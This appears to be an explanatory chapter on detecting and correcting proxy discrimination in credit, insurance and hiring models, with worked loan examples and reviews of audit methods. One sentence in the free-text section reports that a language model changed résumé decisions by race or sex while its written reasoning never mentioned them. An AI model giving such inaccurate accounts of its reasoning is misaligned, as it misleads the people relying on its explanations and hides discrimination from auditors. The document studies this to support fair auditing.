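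Like other averages, Information Value can miss a rare value that strongly indicates group membership. A value that 1% of a group has, and that is 19 times as common inside the group as outside it, adds only about 0.03 to the total. An input with such a value could easily have passed the monitor's test. Errors in the BISG labels could also have hidden some links.

The random forest can combine inputs, so its low score is some evidence that combinations of inputs did not strongly reveal race overall. But the random forest could not show which combinations Upstart's own model formed, so the monitor could not rule out proxies. The monitor suggested that Upstart weigh this risk, and the option of a more interpretable model, against the benefits of its existing model.

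The monitor measured the separate gap in approvals between Black and white applicants with the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. The monitor did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness and treated any ratio below 90% as a gap large enough to matter. The ratio for Black applicants was below 90%. In the loan data, the ratio is 35% divided by 65%, or 54%.

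#### Testing for age

In 2022 Relman Colfax repeated the analysis for sex and age. The inputs raised the F1 score for predicting sex from 0.649 to at most 0.748, which the monitor did not consider substantial. The score for predicting whether someone was 62 or older rose from 0.062 to 0.557.

The monitor therefore took the inputs that best predicted age and checked whether they were useful for anything else. It trained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without those inputs. Removing them made at least one of the models slightly but significantly worse, so they must have contained useful information beyond whether a borrower was above or below 62.

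This is good evidence that the inputs were not acting solely as proxies for being 62 or older. It is weaker evidence that they were not "largely" proxies, because even a small independent contribution can be statistically significant. The younger group also included everyone under 62, so an input could still have been useful because it separated borrowers aged 25 from those aged 60.

One of these inputs was the year of an applicant's most recent degree. It had passed the statistical test, but the monitor still advised Upstart to limit it more strictly. People might see it as standing in for age, and its link to creditworthiness was less direct than that of ordinary credit data. The limit treats all values beyond a certain point as the same. For example, a lender might record every account older than ten years as ten years old. The monitor had declined to make qualitative judgements in 2021,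 but here it made one that changed its advice.

#### How the monitorship ended

In its final report in March 2024, Relman Colfax said it had found no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. Upstart had adopted a version of the monitor's proxy test and the stricter limits on age-related inputs.

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should give up to reduce the gap for Black applicants. The monitor estimated how much the current model's accuracy was likely to vary anyway, and recommended adopting a fairer model if its accuracy fell within that range. Upstart wanted to compare the two models' accuracy directly, and argued that the monitor's approach would make its predictions unacceptably worse. The monitor disagreed but could only make recommendations, and Upstart declined this one. The monitor also found a fairer model that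 would probably have met its standard, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished.

### Who should decide

Different people are best placed to answer different questions about an attribute. Modellers know what it records and whether a more direct measure is available. Credit specialists can explain why it might affect repayment, and people who study housing or education can explain why it differs between groups. Lawyers know which justifications a court is likely to accept. Applicants know how hard it is to change a postcode or repair a credit score.

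Expert judgments about which attributes are proxies aren't necessarily neutral. As *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) notes, earlier research leaves the choice of permissible variables to law or domain knowledge, but warns that those variables can carry past unfairness into the analysis. A credit specialist, for example, may consider an attribute legitimate mainly because lenders have always used it.

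Applicants may worry about attributes that experts overlook. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, gave people without AI expertise a credit-rating model with 20 attributes and asked which ones they would check for unfair outcomes. AI experts working with the same data often choose three: age, sex and foreign-worker status. The 26 participants whose answers were analysed chose six on average, and together they chose every attribute except the size of the loan. Fifteen chose whether the applicant had a telephone, which one participant called "nonsense" as a basis for a credit rating.

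They also disagreed with each other and changed their minds. Five of the 26 left out sex, and ten changed their priorities during the session. One replaced credit history with age after deciding that credit history mattered more to a loan and age did not matter at all. Another thought that a bank worried about an applicant's dependants should check the applicant's salary or savings, which are more direct measures.

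These results show that people disagree about which attributes need protection, but the task differed from identifying proxies. The researchers excluded four people who thought mainly about which attributes a lender should use to judge ability to repay, although their approach was closer to an auditor's third question. Most participants were under 30, and 29 of the 30 people recruited had a degree.

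Political views may matter too. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites research in which very liberal people considered the use of various attributes in bail decisions less fair than very conservative people did, but it also cites a study that found few demographic differences. An auditor who wants others to trust a panel's verdict should therefore record who was on the panel.

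It would be sensible to let each group answer the questions it knows best, and to leave the final label to people who would not benefit from having the model approved. Applicants should take part before the labels are final, because afterwards a complaint may be their only way to object.

### Using complaints to find proxies

Complaints can also help an auditor who has no record of race. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) describes a manager who notices that a hiring tool has ranked a well-qualified Black woman too low and flags her résumé. It proposes using a set of such flags to work out which attributes the unrecorded protected characteristic affects.

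The algorithm looks for pairs of attributes that are correlated in the full data but not among the complaints. If race affects both postcode and qualification, the two will be correlated across all applicants. If nearly everyone who complains belongs to the same racial group, race hardly varies among the complaints, so most of that correlation should disappear there.

In the loan data, the correlation between holding the qualification and living in the north is 0.25 across all applicants. Among the 1,040 members of the protected group whom the bank refused, it is about −0.05, too small for a test on 100 complaints to distinguish from zero. The method would therefore flag both attributes. To keep the qualification from being flagged, someone would have to mark it in advance as "admissible", the paper's word for resolving. The researchers made the same kind of choice in their own experiments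 when they allowed education to affect predictions of income.

On two datasets with published causal graphs, the algorithm found 95% of the proxies. It gave stable results with more than 25 complaints. But the researchers simulated the complaints by sampling people from the disadvantaged group who had received bad outcomes. Real complaints would also come from people in other groups, and would not come from those who never learned why the bank had refused them. The experiments do not show how well the method would work under either condition.

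Complaints may be more useful as leads. If several applicants say a bank refused them after they gave the name of their college, a reviewer has reason to examine that attribute even if it passed the statistical screen.

### Asking a language model

An auditor could ask a language model to suggest how each column might reveal a protected characteristic. This might help with a list of several hundred variables, but a reviewer would need to check the suggestions. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) tested models on choosing between patients and measured how much their choices changed when only attributes linked to a protected group changed. The models gave those attributes the wrong weight. Nominating proxies is a different task, but a model that is wrong about an attribute in one task may also be wrong about it in the other.

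### Conflicts of interest

A lender benefits when reviewers class a profitable attribute as resolving, because it can keep using the attribute and cite it to justify part of a gap. An expert working for a claimant has the opposite incentive. Independent reviewers can have interests too. BLDS, whose statistician worked on the Upstart monitorship, is among the plaintiffs suing the CFPB for abolishing the agency's effects test. Firms that test lending models may gain from rules that require testing.

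Keeping modellers away from the test results protects the review's independence but can make problems harder to fix. Black and colleagues found that some firms now have one team build and test models, but require the modellers to finish their best model before anyone tests it for gaps between groups. This preserves some independence, although the reviewers still work for the business that wants to use the model.

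A stronger check is to have two reviewers label the attributes separately and then compare their answers. If one works for the lender and an organisation representing applicants chose the other, their disagreements will show which labels depend on who assigns them. Upstart and its critics used a partial version of this check when they chose a monitor together.

A statement of interests like Sharma's helps readers to judge a review, but it cannot supply the views of people who did not take part. Companies may also still keep some details secret. The public version of Relman Colfax's 2022 report does not name one category of input that helped to predict age, so outsiders cannot ask why that category should affect a loan.

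Reviewers also need some way to make lenders respond to their conclusions. A lender could agree in advance to remove any attribute the reviewers class as a proxy, or to publish its reasons for keeping it. Upstart was free to reject the monitor's advice on accuracy, but the final report set out both sides' arguments, so regulators and applicants can see what the company refused to do and why.

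## Testing whether the model relies on a proxy

A loan applicant's postcode can reveal their race, and most reviewers would class it as a proxy, but neither fact shows that the bank's model uses it. Huang and Hooker similarly argue that proxy discrimination is plausible if an insurer's inputs predict race accurately, but that the prediction doesn't measure how much of it occurs in a particular pricing model. New York's financial regulator asks for stronger evidence, requiring insurers to work out which variables lead to different results for protected and comparison groups.

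The simplest way to find out whether an attribute affects decisions is to change it and see whether the decisions change.

### Changing the postcode at random

The auditor replaces the postcode on each of the 3,200 loan applications with that of an applicant drawn at random from the whole pool, then runs the model again. Half the pool lives in the north and half in the south, so the postcode changes for half the applicants. Each change moves the probability of approval by 30 percentage points, so the average change across all applications is 15 points.

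The auditor has to ignore the direction of each change when calculating this average. Southerners who move north gain as much as northerners who move south lose, so the overall approval rate stays at 50%. An auditor who looked only at that rate would conclude that postcodes made no difference.

The gap between the groups shrinks from 30 points to 15, as it did when the bank ignored postcodes. If the auditor instead draws each new postcode from the applicant's own racial group, many individual decisions still change, but the gap stays at 30 points. The model uses postcodes in both tests, but only the first test breaks the link between postcode and race.

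Random changes can create impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The model's response to them is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. The auditor can avoid most of these cases by drawing replacement values from people who are similar in other respects. In the loan data, drawing only from applicants with the same qualification lowers the average movement slightly, to 14 points.

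An average can also hide a severe effect on a few people. Suppose a model refuses loans to everyone from a postcode where 1% of applicants live. Randomly reassigning postcodes would move fewer than 2% of applicants into or out of that postcode, so the average effect would be tiny. The auditor should therefore also report the largest effects and who experiences them.

### Looking inside the model

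Some proxies do not show up when an auditor changes one input at a time. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with banks in a city that has two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. One bank lends in one postcode of each kind, for reasons unrelated to race. Another favours the mostly white postcodes but hides the pattern by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline.

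In both cases, changing the postcode can change the decision, and the decisions have no overall association with race. But the second bank's model contains a step that checks whether the applicant lives in a white area. To find such steps, Datta and colleagues proposed the following procedure:

1. Split the model into components. A component can be a single condition, a combination of inputs or the whole model.
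2. Measure how strongly each component's result is associated with the protected attribute.
3. Measure each component's influence, by replacing its result with the one it gives for another person drawn at random and counting how often the final decision changes.
4. Report every component whose association is at least ε (epsilon) and whose influence is at least δ (delta). The auditor chooses both thresholds.

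The association runs from 0 to 1 and is a form of mutual information. If X is the component's result, Z is the protected attribute and H measures uncertainty in bits, then

association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

The two terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty that remains about each variable after learning the other. For the loan postcode, both terms are 0.81 bits and the uncertainty about the pair is 1.81 bits, so the association is 0.10.

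Because the formula counts prediction in both directions, a component scores highly only if it contains information about race and little else. Datta and colleagues chose this because enough inputs together can predict almost any protected attribute, so a one-way measure would flag most models. But if only the last digit of a postcode indicates race, the test will flag a model that uses that digit and may not flag one that uses the postcode in some other way.

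The loan model approves people with a certain probability, so the influence in this table is the average change in that probability.

| Component | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.10 | 15 points |
| Qualification | 0.10 | 15 points |
| Both together | 0.15 | 26 points |

An auditor who set ε at 0.12 would clear each input but flag the combination, so the method can find a proxy built from several inputs that pass the test individually. Here the combination is the model's entire score, but in a larger model it could be one of thousands of intermediate steps.

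To list these steps, the auditor needs access to the model's internals. Datta and colleagues prove that this is more than a matter of convenience. They set out four reasonable requirements for a definition of proxy use:

- A model that is influenced by race as an input counts as using race.
- It still counts if something that predicts race perfectly takes the place of race.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
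- A model whose inputs are unrelated to race does not count.

No definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet all four requirements, because two programs can produce identical outputs by different steps, and a proxy that is visible in one may cancel out in the other. Datta and colleagues therefore define proxy use in terms of how the program is written. A developer can still hide a proxy by rewriting the program, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with deliberate evasion.

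The method detects proxy use but can't determine whether it is acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave that judgment to the people who review each component the search reports, whom they call a "normative judgment oracle". In one experiment, they removed sex from a set of Japanese credit applications and trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no conditions. The first condition was whether the applicant was unemployed. This was more closely associated with sex than the tree's final decisions were, but a lender could still have a good reason to ask about unemployment.

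They also gave hairstyle as an example of an attribute that US law did not treat as a proxy for race, two years before California passed the CROWN Act.

The 2017 software worked on decision trees, linear models and similar methods, but neural networks were too large for it. It could also miss a proxy spread over many components of the model, each with only a weak influence.

### A faster search for linear models

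The search was also slow, because a model can have an enormous number of components. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) presents a much faster version for models that add up weighted inputs. The loan model is one of these. It starts at 20% and adds 30 points for the qualification and another 30 for a northern postcode.

In their version, a component can include any fraction of each term, such as all of the postcode's contribution and half of the qualification's. A component's association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. The loan postcode has an association of 0.25 and an influence of 0.4. The whole score has an association of 0.40 and an influence of 1.

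The algorithm looks for the most influential component whose association is at least ε. If that component's influence is below δ, the model contains no proxy at those thresholds. Yeom and colleagues recommend setting neither threshold much above 0.05. An association of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

An exact search finds every proxy and gives no false alarms, but the computation sometimes fails to finish. A faster approximation also misses no proxies, so an auditor can rely on it when it reports none. But it overestimates influence, typically by a factor of three or four in one experiment, so it can report a proxy that isn't there. In that experiment, the most influential component with an association of at least 0.03 had an influence of 0.11, but the approximation gave 0.38. An auditor who had set the influence threshold δ at 0.2 would have received a false alarm.

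The algorithm can also exempt one input that someone has judged acceptable, much like a resolving attribute. It exempts a component only if the component stops being a proxy once that input is removed, and if the component is not much more closely associated with the protected attribute than the input is. Suppose the auditor of the loans sets ε at 0.3 and exempts the qualification. Without the qualification, only the postcode remains, and its association of 0.25 is below ε. But the whole score's association is 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the qualification, so the algorithm still reports the score unless the auditor tolerates a difference of 0.15.

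Yeom and colleagues tested the method on two sets of crime data. The first came from the Strategic Subject List, in which Chicago police scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The real model was not available, so they trained a linear model to imitate it, using the records of 290,085 people. The imitation explained about 80% of the variation in the scores and contained only weak proxies for race. After they exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy had an association of 0.033 or more. That exemption is open to dispute, since someone has to decide who is recorded as a gang member.

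The second dataset described 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict the rate of violent crime from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white shares of a community's population. The input most closely associated with it had an association of 0.73, but a component made from 58 inputs had an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one input made little difference, because others carried nearly the same information. The data describe communities rather than individuals, so the experiment does not show how accurately such a model would reveal one person's race.

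The component search can also expose a superficial repair. Suppose a police force's risk model discriminates by race, and the force arbitrarily lowers the scores of some people in the disadvantaged group until the two groups' averages match. A comparison of averages would no longer find a difference, but the new model would still contain the original score as a component and apply it to everyone whose score the force had not lowered.

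### Measuring the loss of accuracy

An auditor without access to a model's internals can obscure an attribute and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. In the loan example, assume again that 90% of applicants with both attributes would repay, 80% of those with one and 70% of those with neither. A decision is correct if the bank approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. The model's decisions are correct 53.8% of the time with the real postcodes and 51.9% of the time with random ones.

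This drop of about two points is much smaller than the 15-point average effect on approvals because it measures how useful the postcode is for predicting repayment, not how much the postcode affects decisions. If the repayment rate were 80% for every combination of postcode and qualification, obscuring the postcode would not reduce accuracy, but it would change just as many decisions. A bank that refuses people by postcode for no good reason could therefore pass an accuracy test.

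If only the postcode is obscured, the qualification can also still reveal race. Datta and colleagues describe a more thorough version, which Philip Adler and colleagues developed in 2016. It obscures proxies for the protected attribute throughout the data and uses the resulting loss of accuracy to measure that attribute's indirect influence. It does not require access to the model's internals, but it assumes that the chosen algorithms can learn how the protected attribute relates to the other inputs. If they miss a link, some information about the attribute stays in the data.

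### Splitting a price into direct and proxy effects

Insurance researchers have recently begun to ask more specifically how much of an attribute's effect on a price comes from what it reveals about a protected characteristic. In *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026) answer this using derivatives, which measure how fast one quantity changes with another.

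Suppose men and women with the same attributes have different expected claims, and an insurer leaves sex out of its model. The model's price for a customer is then an average:

price = P(man) × expected claims for men + P(woman) × expected claims for women

The two probabilities depend on the customer's other attributes, so a change in age can affect the price in two ways. The direct effect is the change in expected claims for each sex. The proxy effect is the change in the probability that the customer is a woman, multiplied by the difference in expected claims between women and men.

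The first test used motor insurance policies in which women's expected claims were about 33% lower than those of men with the same attributes. Age was a very weak predictor of sex. For a typical customer, the estimates imply that each extra year of age lowers the probability of being a woman by about a quarter of a percentage point. If a man's expected claims were €100, an extra year would add only about 8 cents through the proxy effect. Abootalebi and colleagues then altered the data so that age was about ten times as strongly linked to sex. The proxy effects grew about tenfold, but the direct effects were still larger overall.

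Their second dataset had about 172,000 records and eleven categorical attributes. Derivatives need smooth changes, so they converted the categories into numerical coordinates and added up the effects along the path from one category to another. They changed one attribute at a time for 1,000 policyholders. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%.

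In one case, an attribute affected the price in two opposite ways. Customers in one category made fewer claims, which lowered their price, but they were also more likely to be women, which raised it slightly because women claimed a little more often. A single figure for the attribute's total effect would have hidden these opposing effects.

These calculations measure a proxy effect in money and can identify the customers it affects most. The auditor does not have to retrain the insurer's model, but needs records of the protected attribute and separate estimates for each group. The method also defines "proxy" narrowly. In the loan table, both racial groups have the same approval rate in every row, so a calculation based on approvals would give the postcode a proxy effect of zero, even though the model relies heavily on postcodes. The auditor would need repayment records instead, as with Prince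 and Schwarcz's similar definition.

### Names, colleges and dialects in free text

A résumé or cover letter may reveal a person's race or sex through a name, a college or a way of writing, and a language model that reads it can respond to any of these. Because these clues are not in a separate column that an auditor can resample, as a postcode might be, the usual test is to write two versions of a text that differ only in the suspected clue.

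Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models treat a candidate's college as a proxy for race. They added one line to anonymised IT résumés, saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. They then asked four models with downloadable weights whether to interview each candidate, using a prompt that included details about a real company and a warning against bias.

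The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. The largest gap in interview rates across this experiment and another was 7.6 percentage points. In the other experiment, race was easier to identify and the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside the models, which the 2017 method could not do with neural networks. As a language model reads, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for Black and white people in a separate set of invented scenarios, and used the difference to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to race. When a model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction, and they did the same for sex. The gaps generally fell below 2.5 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7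 points.

This test meets both of the conditions that Datta and colleagues set, since the direction is associated with race and changing it alters the decision. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, but the direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so the smaller gap suggests that race was an important part of the signal. Karvonen and Marks accept that they cannot rule out other explanations.

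Reading a model's explanations is no substitute for such tests. In another experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but neither race nor sex appeared in its written reasoning for any of them.

Comparing two versions of a résumé shows that a clue affects the score, but real candidates also differ in education and experience. To separate these influences, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used US population statistics to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations in *PopResume*, with names, education and work history related roughly as they are among real workers. They classed education and experience as legitimate influences on a score, and names and home states as proxies, but noted that other classifications were possible.

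The 120 tests covered race as well as sex, across different models, occupations and résumé formats. In 53 of them, both the qualifications and the proxies had a measurable effect. In six, the direct effect of the protected attribute and its indirect effect through the other attributes cancelled out, so a simple comparison of average scores would have shown no difference.

Yu and colleagues found direct effects in 49 of the 80 tests where the résumé did not state the candidate's race or sex and had no photograph. In these tests, the models could only have inferred race or sex from other details, such as names. The analysis also grouped detailed attributes into broader categories, so some of the direct effects it reports may be effects of names.

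Dialect is harder for an applicant to remove than a name. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared 19 models' ratings of texts in African American Vernacular English and Standard American English. All 19 rated the African American Vernacular English texts lower for professional tone, by 0.774 on average, and their writers as less employable, by 0.305 on average. The employability difference was statistically significant for 14 models. Ratings differed much more consistently by dialect than by names that indicated race.

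The format of a test can affect its result. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The tweets in each pair had the same intent but were in different dialects. The models showed more bias when they rated the two tweets together than when they rated them separately. An employer that uses a model to rank applicants should therefore test it on rankings.

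A dialect can also signal prestige as well as race. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested judgements about housing using dialects that included Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found separate biases linked to racial identity and to the dialect's prestige. An auditor who tested only African American English could miss the effect on Nigerian applicants.

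Sharma suggests detecting messages that reveal a person's group and rewriting them in standard English before the model reads them. He notes that researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves the meaning, and a mistake could harm the applicants the method is supposed to protect.

### Removing, replacing or adjusting the attribute

If a model relies on an unacceptable proxy, the lender can remove it, replace it or adjust it so that it reveals less about the protected attribute. Removal is a popular remedy, and Ceccon and colleagues observe that policymakers may expect developers to eliminate strong proxies.

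Removing a proxy can be less effective than it looks, because the retrained model may give more weight to other attributes. Suppose the bank deletes postcodes and trains a new model on its past approvals. As in the regression without postcodes, the qualification takes on part of their effect, and the new model approves about 69% of qualified applicants and 31% of unqualified ones. The gap between the racial groups falls from 30 points to 18.75. It fell further, to 15, when the auditor randomised postcodes and left the rest of the model unchanged.

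Deleting race itself can have the same effect. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) describes loan clerks who set interest rates by salary and race but ignore postcodes. If a model is trained on their decisions with race removed from the data, it will start to use postcodes in proportion to how closely they correlate with race, which turns the clerks' direct discrimination into redlining.

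Grabowicz and colleagues suggest removing the influence of race while keeping the influence of every other attribute at its original level. In the loan example, this would keep the qualification's effect at 30 points after the postcode was removed, and the gap would be 15 points. For insurance, Mathias Lindholm and colleagues proposed a related method in 2022. The insurer estimates separate prices for men and women, then averages them using the same proportions for every customer, so that no attribute can affect the price by revealing sex. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a way to handle several protected attributes together. These methods need data on the protected attribute, which many lenders do not have.

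Replacement works best when a less revealing version of the attribute serves the same purpose. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult census data and found that its first condition used a person's relationship to the householder, which reveals sex through the values "husband" and "wife". They considered it ideal to remove what indicates sex from the attribute. A lender could do this by recording both values as "married".

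The demonstration used an automatic repair instead. It replaces part of the model with a constant, choosing the part whose replacement reduces accuracy the least while bringing the proxy below the thresholds. Here it replaced a condition about education further down the tree. The relationship condition stayed but had much less influence. A reviewer should check a repair like this, because the algorithm may remove a legitimate attribute and leave the questionable one.

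#### Sharma's adjuster

Sharma proposes keeping the proxy but altering its value for each person. He trains a second model, the adjuster, which uses a person's other attributes to calculate a correction to add to the proxy. The training penalises large corrections and a high concentration of the protected group at any value of the adjusted proxy. Reducing the penalty on large corrections makes the adjustment stronger. The adjuster requires people's group membership during training but not when the lender uses it.

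He tested this on 2018 Californian census data, with education as the proxy for the category "some other race" and a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The model's AUC was 0.896 with education and 0.887 without it. The table compares the neural-network version of the adjuster with adding random noise to education.

| Version of education | Highest group share | Share of the AUC gain kept |
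|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 100% |
| Adjusted, weakest setting | 29% | 98% |
| Adjusted, second setting | 24% | 89% |
| Adjusted, third setting | 16% | 77% |
| Adjusted, strongest setting | 14% | 51% |
| With random noise | 26% | 11% |

The threshold in this test was 28%, so the weakest setting failed and the three stronger ones passed. Random noise could also bring education below the threshold, but it removed most of the benefit. A decision-tree version of the adjuster gave similar results.

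Education raised the AUC by only about 0.01, so a lender might decide it was simpler to remove it than to adjust it. Adjustment is more attractive when an attribute adds a lot of accuracy. In Sharma's experiments with artificial data, the most useful proxies added 0.042 to 0.051, and the adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of that gain.

A more serious problem is that a model may be able to undo the adjustment. The correction depends only on the person's other attributes, which the lender's model also receives, so a sufficiently flexible model could learn the correction and recover the original value. The adjusted attribute reveals less about the group by itself, but the full set of inputs contains as much information about the group as before. An auditor should therefore check what the adjusted attribute reveals in combination with the others, and whether the retrained model still relies on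 that information.

Sharma notes that the law is also unsettled on whether a lender may use protected characteristics to develop a model in this way, even if the finished model never receives them.

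## Leaving proxies out when explaining a gap between groups

Once reviewers have classed the loan postcode as a proxy, the auditor has to keep it from excusing the gap in approvals. "Leaving the postcode out" could mean any of three acts:

- refusing to let the postcode justify any part of the 30-point gap
- removing the postcode from the model
- omitting the postcode from the reasons that the bank gives to people it has refused

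A proxy can be left out of an auditor's explanation, a bank's model or its refusal letters without being left out of the other two. For example, an auditor can refuse to accept the postcode as a justification for a gap while the model goes on using it. Removing the postcode from the model changes the bank's decisions and therefore the gap, but only leaving it out of refusal letters changes neither, and may mislead applicants about why the bank turned them down.

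When an auditor asks how much of an existing gap is justified, only the refusal to accept the proxy as a justification matters. The auditor applies this refusal by leaving the proxy out of the attributes held equal when comparing the two groups.

### Holding attributes equal

An auditor who accepts the qualification as a justification should compare people with the same qualification. In the loan data, this leaves a gap of 15 points at each level.

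| Applicants | Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 870 of 1,200 (72.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | −15 points |
| Unqualified | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 330 of 1,200 (27.5%) | −15 points |

These 15 points come from postcodes. At either level of qualification, 75% of the comparison group lives in the north, compared with 25% of the protected group. The model adds 30 points for a northern address, so the comparison group gains 15 more points on average (75% of 30 minus 25% of 30).

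If the auditor holds the postcode equal as well, the gap disappears, because the model treats everyone with the same two attributes alike. If the auditor holds neither equal, the gap is the full 30 points. The result therefore depends on the conditioning set, meaning the attributes that the auditor holds equal:

| Risk difference | Postcode not held equal | Postcode held equal |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualification not held equal** | −30 points | −15 points |
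| **Qualification held equal** | −15 points | 0 |

All four figures describe the same model and the same 3,200 applications. Only resolving attributes belong in the conditioning set, not proxy or context attributes. The size of the gap can therefore depend on whether an attribute counts as resolving, but not on whether it counts as a proxy or as context.

### Hiding discrimination and inventing it

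An auditor can choose the wrong conditioning set by omitting a variable that belongs in it or including one that doesn't. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting errors omitted variable bias and included variable bias.

Included-variable bias occurs when the auditor holds something equal that should not excuse a difference. An auditor who accepts the qualification as a reason for a difference, but not the postcode, should report a gap of 15 points. Also holding the postcode equal would reduce the gap to zero. Jung and colleagues point out that a study of redlining that held neighbourhood equal would also find no racial discrimination, because lenders used neighbourhood to exclude people.

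The same error can arise with an attribute that seems legitimate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out many of its Black employees. The legal scholar Ian Ayres observed that controlling for diplomas would probably have shrunk the racial gap but would not have helped the employer's case, because the diploma requirement was the practice being challenged. The US Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance. If the loan qualification has as little to do with repayment, the right figure for the bank is 30 points.

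Omitted-variable bias is the opposite error, in which the auditor fails to hold equal something that does justify a difference, often because nobody recorded it. Without data on qualifications, the auditor of the loans would report a gap of 30 points instead of 15.

This error can also make a model look discriminatory when it isn't. If the bank ignored postcodes, the remaining gap of 15 points would come entirely from the qualification. Someone who accepted the qualification as a justification would find no unjustified gap, but an auditor without data on qualifications would report all 15 points as unjustified, even after holding the postcode equal.

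*Applied and Filtered* (2026) is an audit of a public employment agency whose data contained nothing on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so the auditors could not check whether similarly qualified people fared alike. They found differences between groups at several stages of recruitment, but presented them as signs of possible unfairness and did not claim that any part of the system caused them.

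The two errors can also cancel out. An auditor who held postcode equal but had no data on qualifications would report a gap of 15 points, which is the right figure if only qualifications are accepted as an explanation. But that gap would come entirely from differences in qualifications and would leave out the effect of postcodes.

Sometimes an auditor can at least work out the direction of an error. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges, gives the example of a pay case with no data on skill. If the women are known to be more skilled than the men on average, the true pay gap between equally skilled people is probably larger than the measured gap. The expert can then present the measured gap as a cautious estimate.

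### Conditional demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a model to approve every group at the same rate. Conditional demographic parity requires this only among people who are alike in certain permitted respects. If D is the decision, A the protected attribute and Z the conditioning set, the requirement is

D ⊥ A | Z

which means that among people with the same Z, the decision is independent of the protected attribute.

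*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes the two extremes. If Z is empty, the requirement is ordinary demographic parity, and the loan model fails by 30 points. If Z contains every attribute, the requirement amounts to fairness through unawareness, and any model that does not use race itself will pass. A lender that chose the permitted attributes itself could therefore pass by listing everything its model uses.

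To prevent this, the paper requires that permitted attributes reflect real differences in risk across groups and not act as proxies. Someone must therefore still judge which attributes are proxies. *Who Should Be Generated?* notes that the mathematics cannot justify what goes into Z.

The choice of Z can also settle legal questions. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) discusses whether US law against sex discrimination covers sexual orientation. Suppose an employer refuses to hire gay men or lesbians. It treats a woman who is attracted to women worse than a man who is attracted to women, but no worse than a man who is attracted to men. The employer is discriminating by sex if Z, the attribute held equal, is the sex a person is attracted to, but not if Z is the person's orientation.

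*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) applies conditional demographic parity to the Berkeley admissions case and, with department as the permitted attribute, finds a justification for the gap between men's and women's admission rates. Anyone who believed that the university had steered women towards the more competitive departments would leave department out of the permitted attributes.

Huang and Hooker applied a version of this test to the 34 Illinois car insurers. With measures of risk and geography held equal, all 34 charged $34 to $158 more a year in ZIP codes with large minority populations. Only 16 of the same insurers had exceeded the size threshold in the coefficient-shift test, so whether a company passes can depend on which test a regulator adopts.

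### Explained and unexplained differences

Instead of passing or failing a model, an auditor can divide the gap into a part that resolving attributes explain and a part that they don't. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), a survey, gives this formula, in which e stands for each value of the resolving attribute:

explained difference = Σ [P(e | protected group) − P(e | comparison group)] × P*(approval | e)

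P* is the simple average of the two groups' approval rates for people with that value. In the loan data, it is 65% for qualified applicants, halfway between 57.5% and 72.5%, and 35% for unqualified ones. The calculation is then:

- Qualified: (25% − 75%) × 65% = −32.5 points
- Unqualified: (75% − 25%) × 35% = +17.5 points

The total is −15, so the qualification explains 15 points of the 30-point gap and leaves 15 unexplained.

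Using the simple average affects the result. An analyst might more naturally use the approval rate for all qualified applicants together, which is 68.75%, and for all unqualified ones, which is 31.25%. That would raise the explained part of the gap to 18.75 points and lower the unexplained part to 11.25. Most qualified applicants belong to the comparison group and live in the north, so the combined rate includes some of the advantage of a northern postcode. Part of the gap due to postcode would therefore count as explained, even though the auditor never put postcode in the conditioning set.

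A single figure for the unexplained difference can also hide gaps in opposite directions. If the model put the protected group 15 points behind among qualified applicants and 15 points ahead among unqualified ones, the unexplained difference would be zero. An auditor should therefore report the gap at each level of qualification as well as the total.

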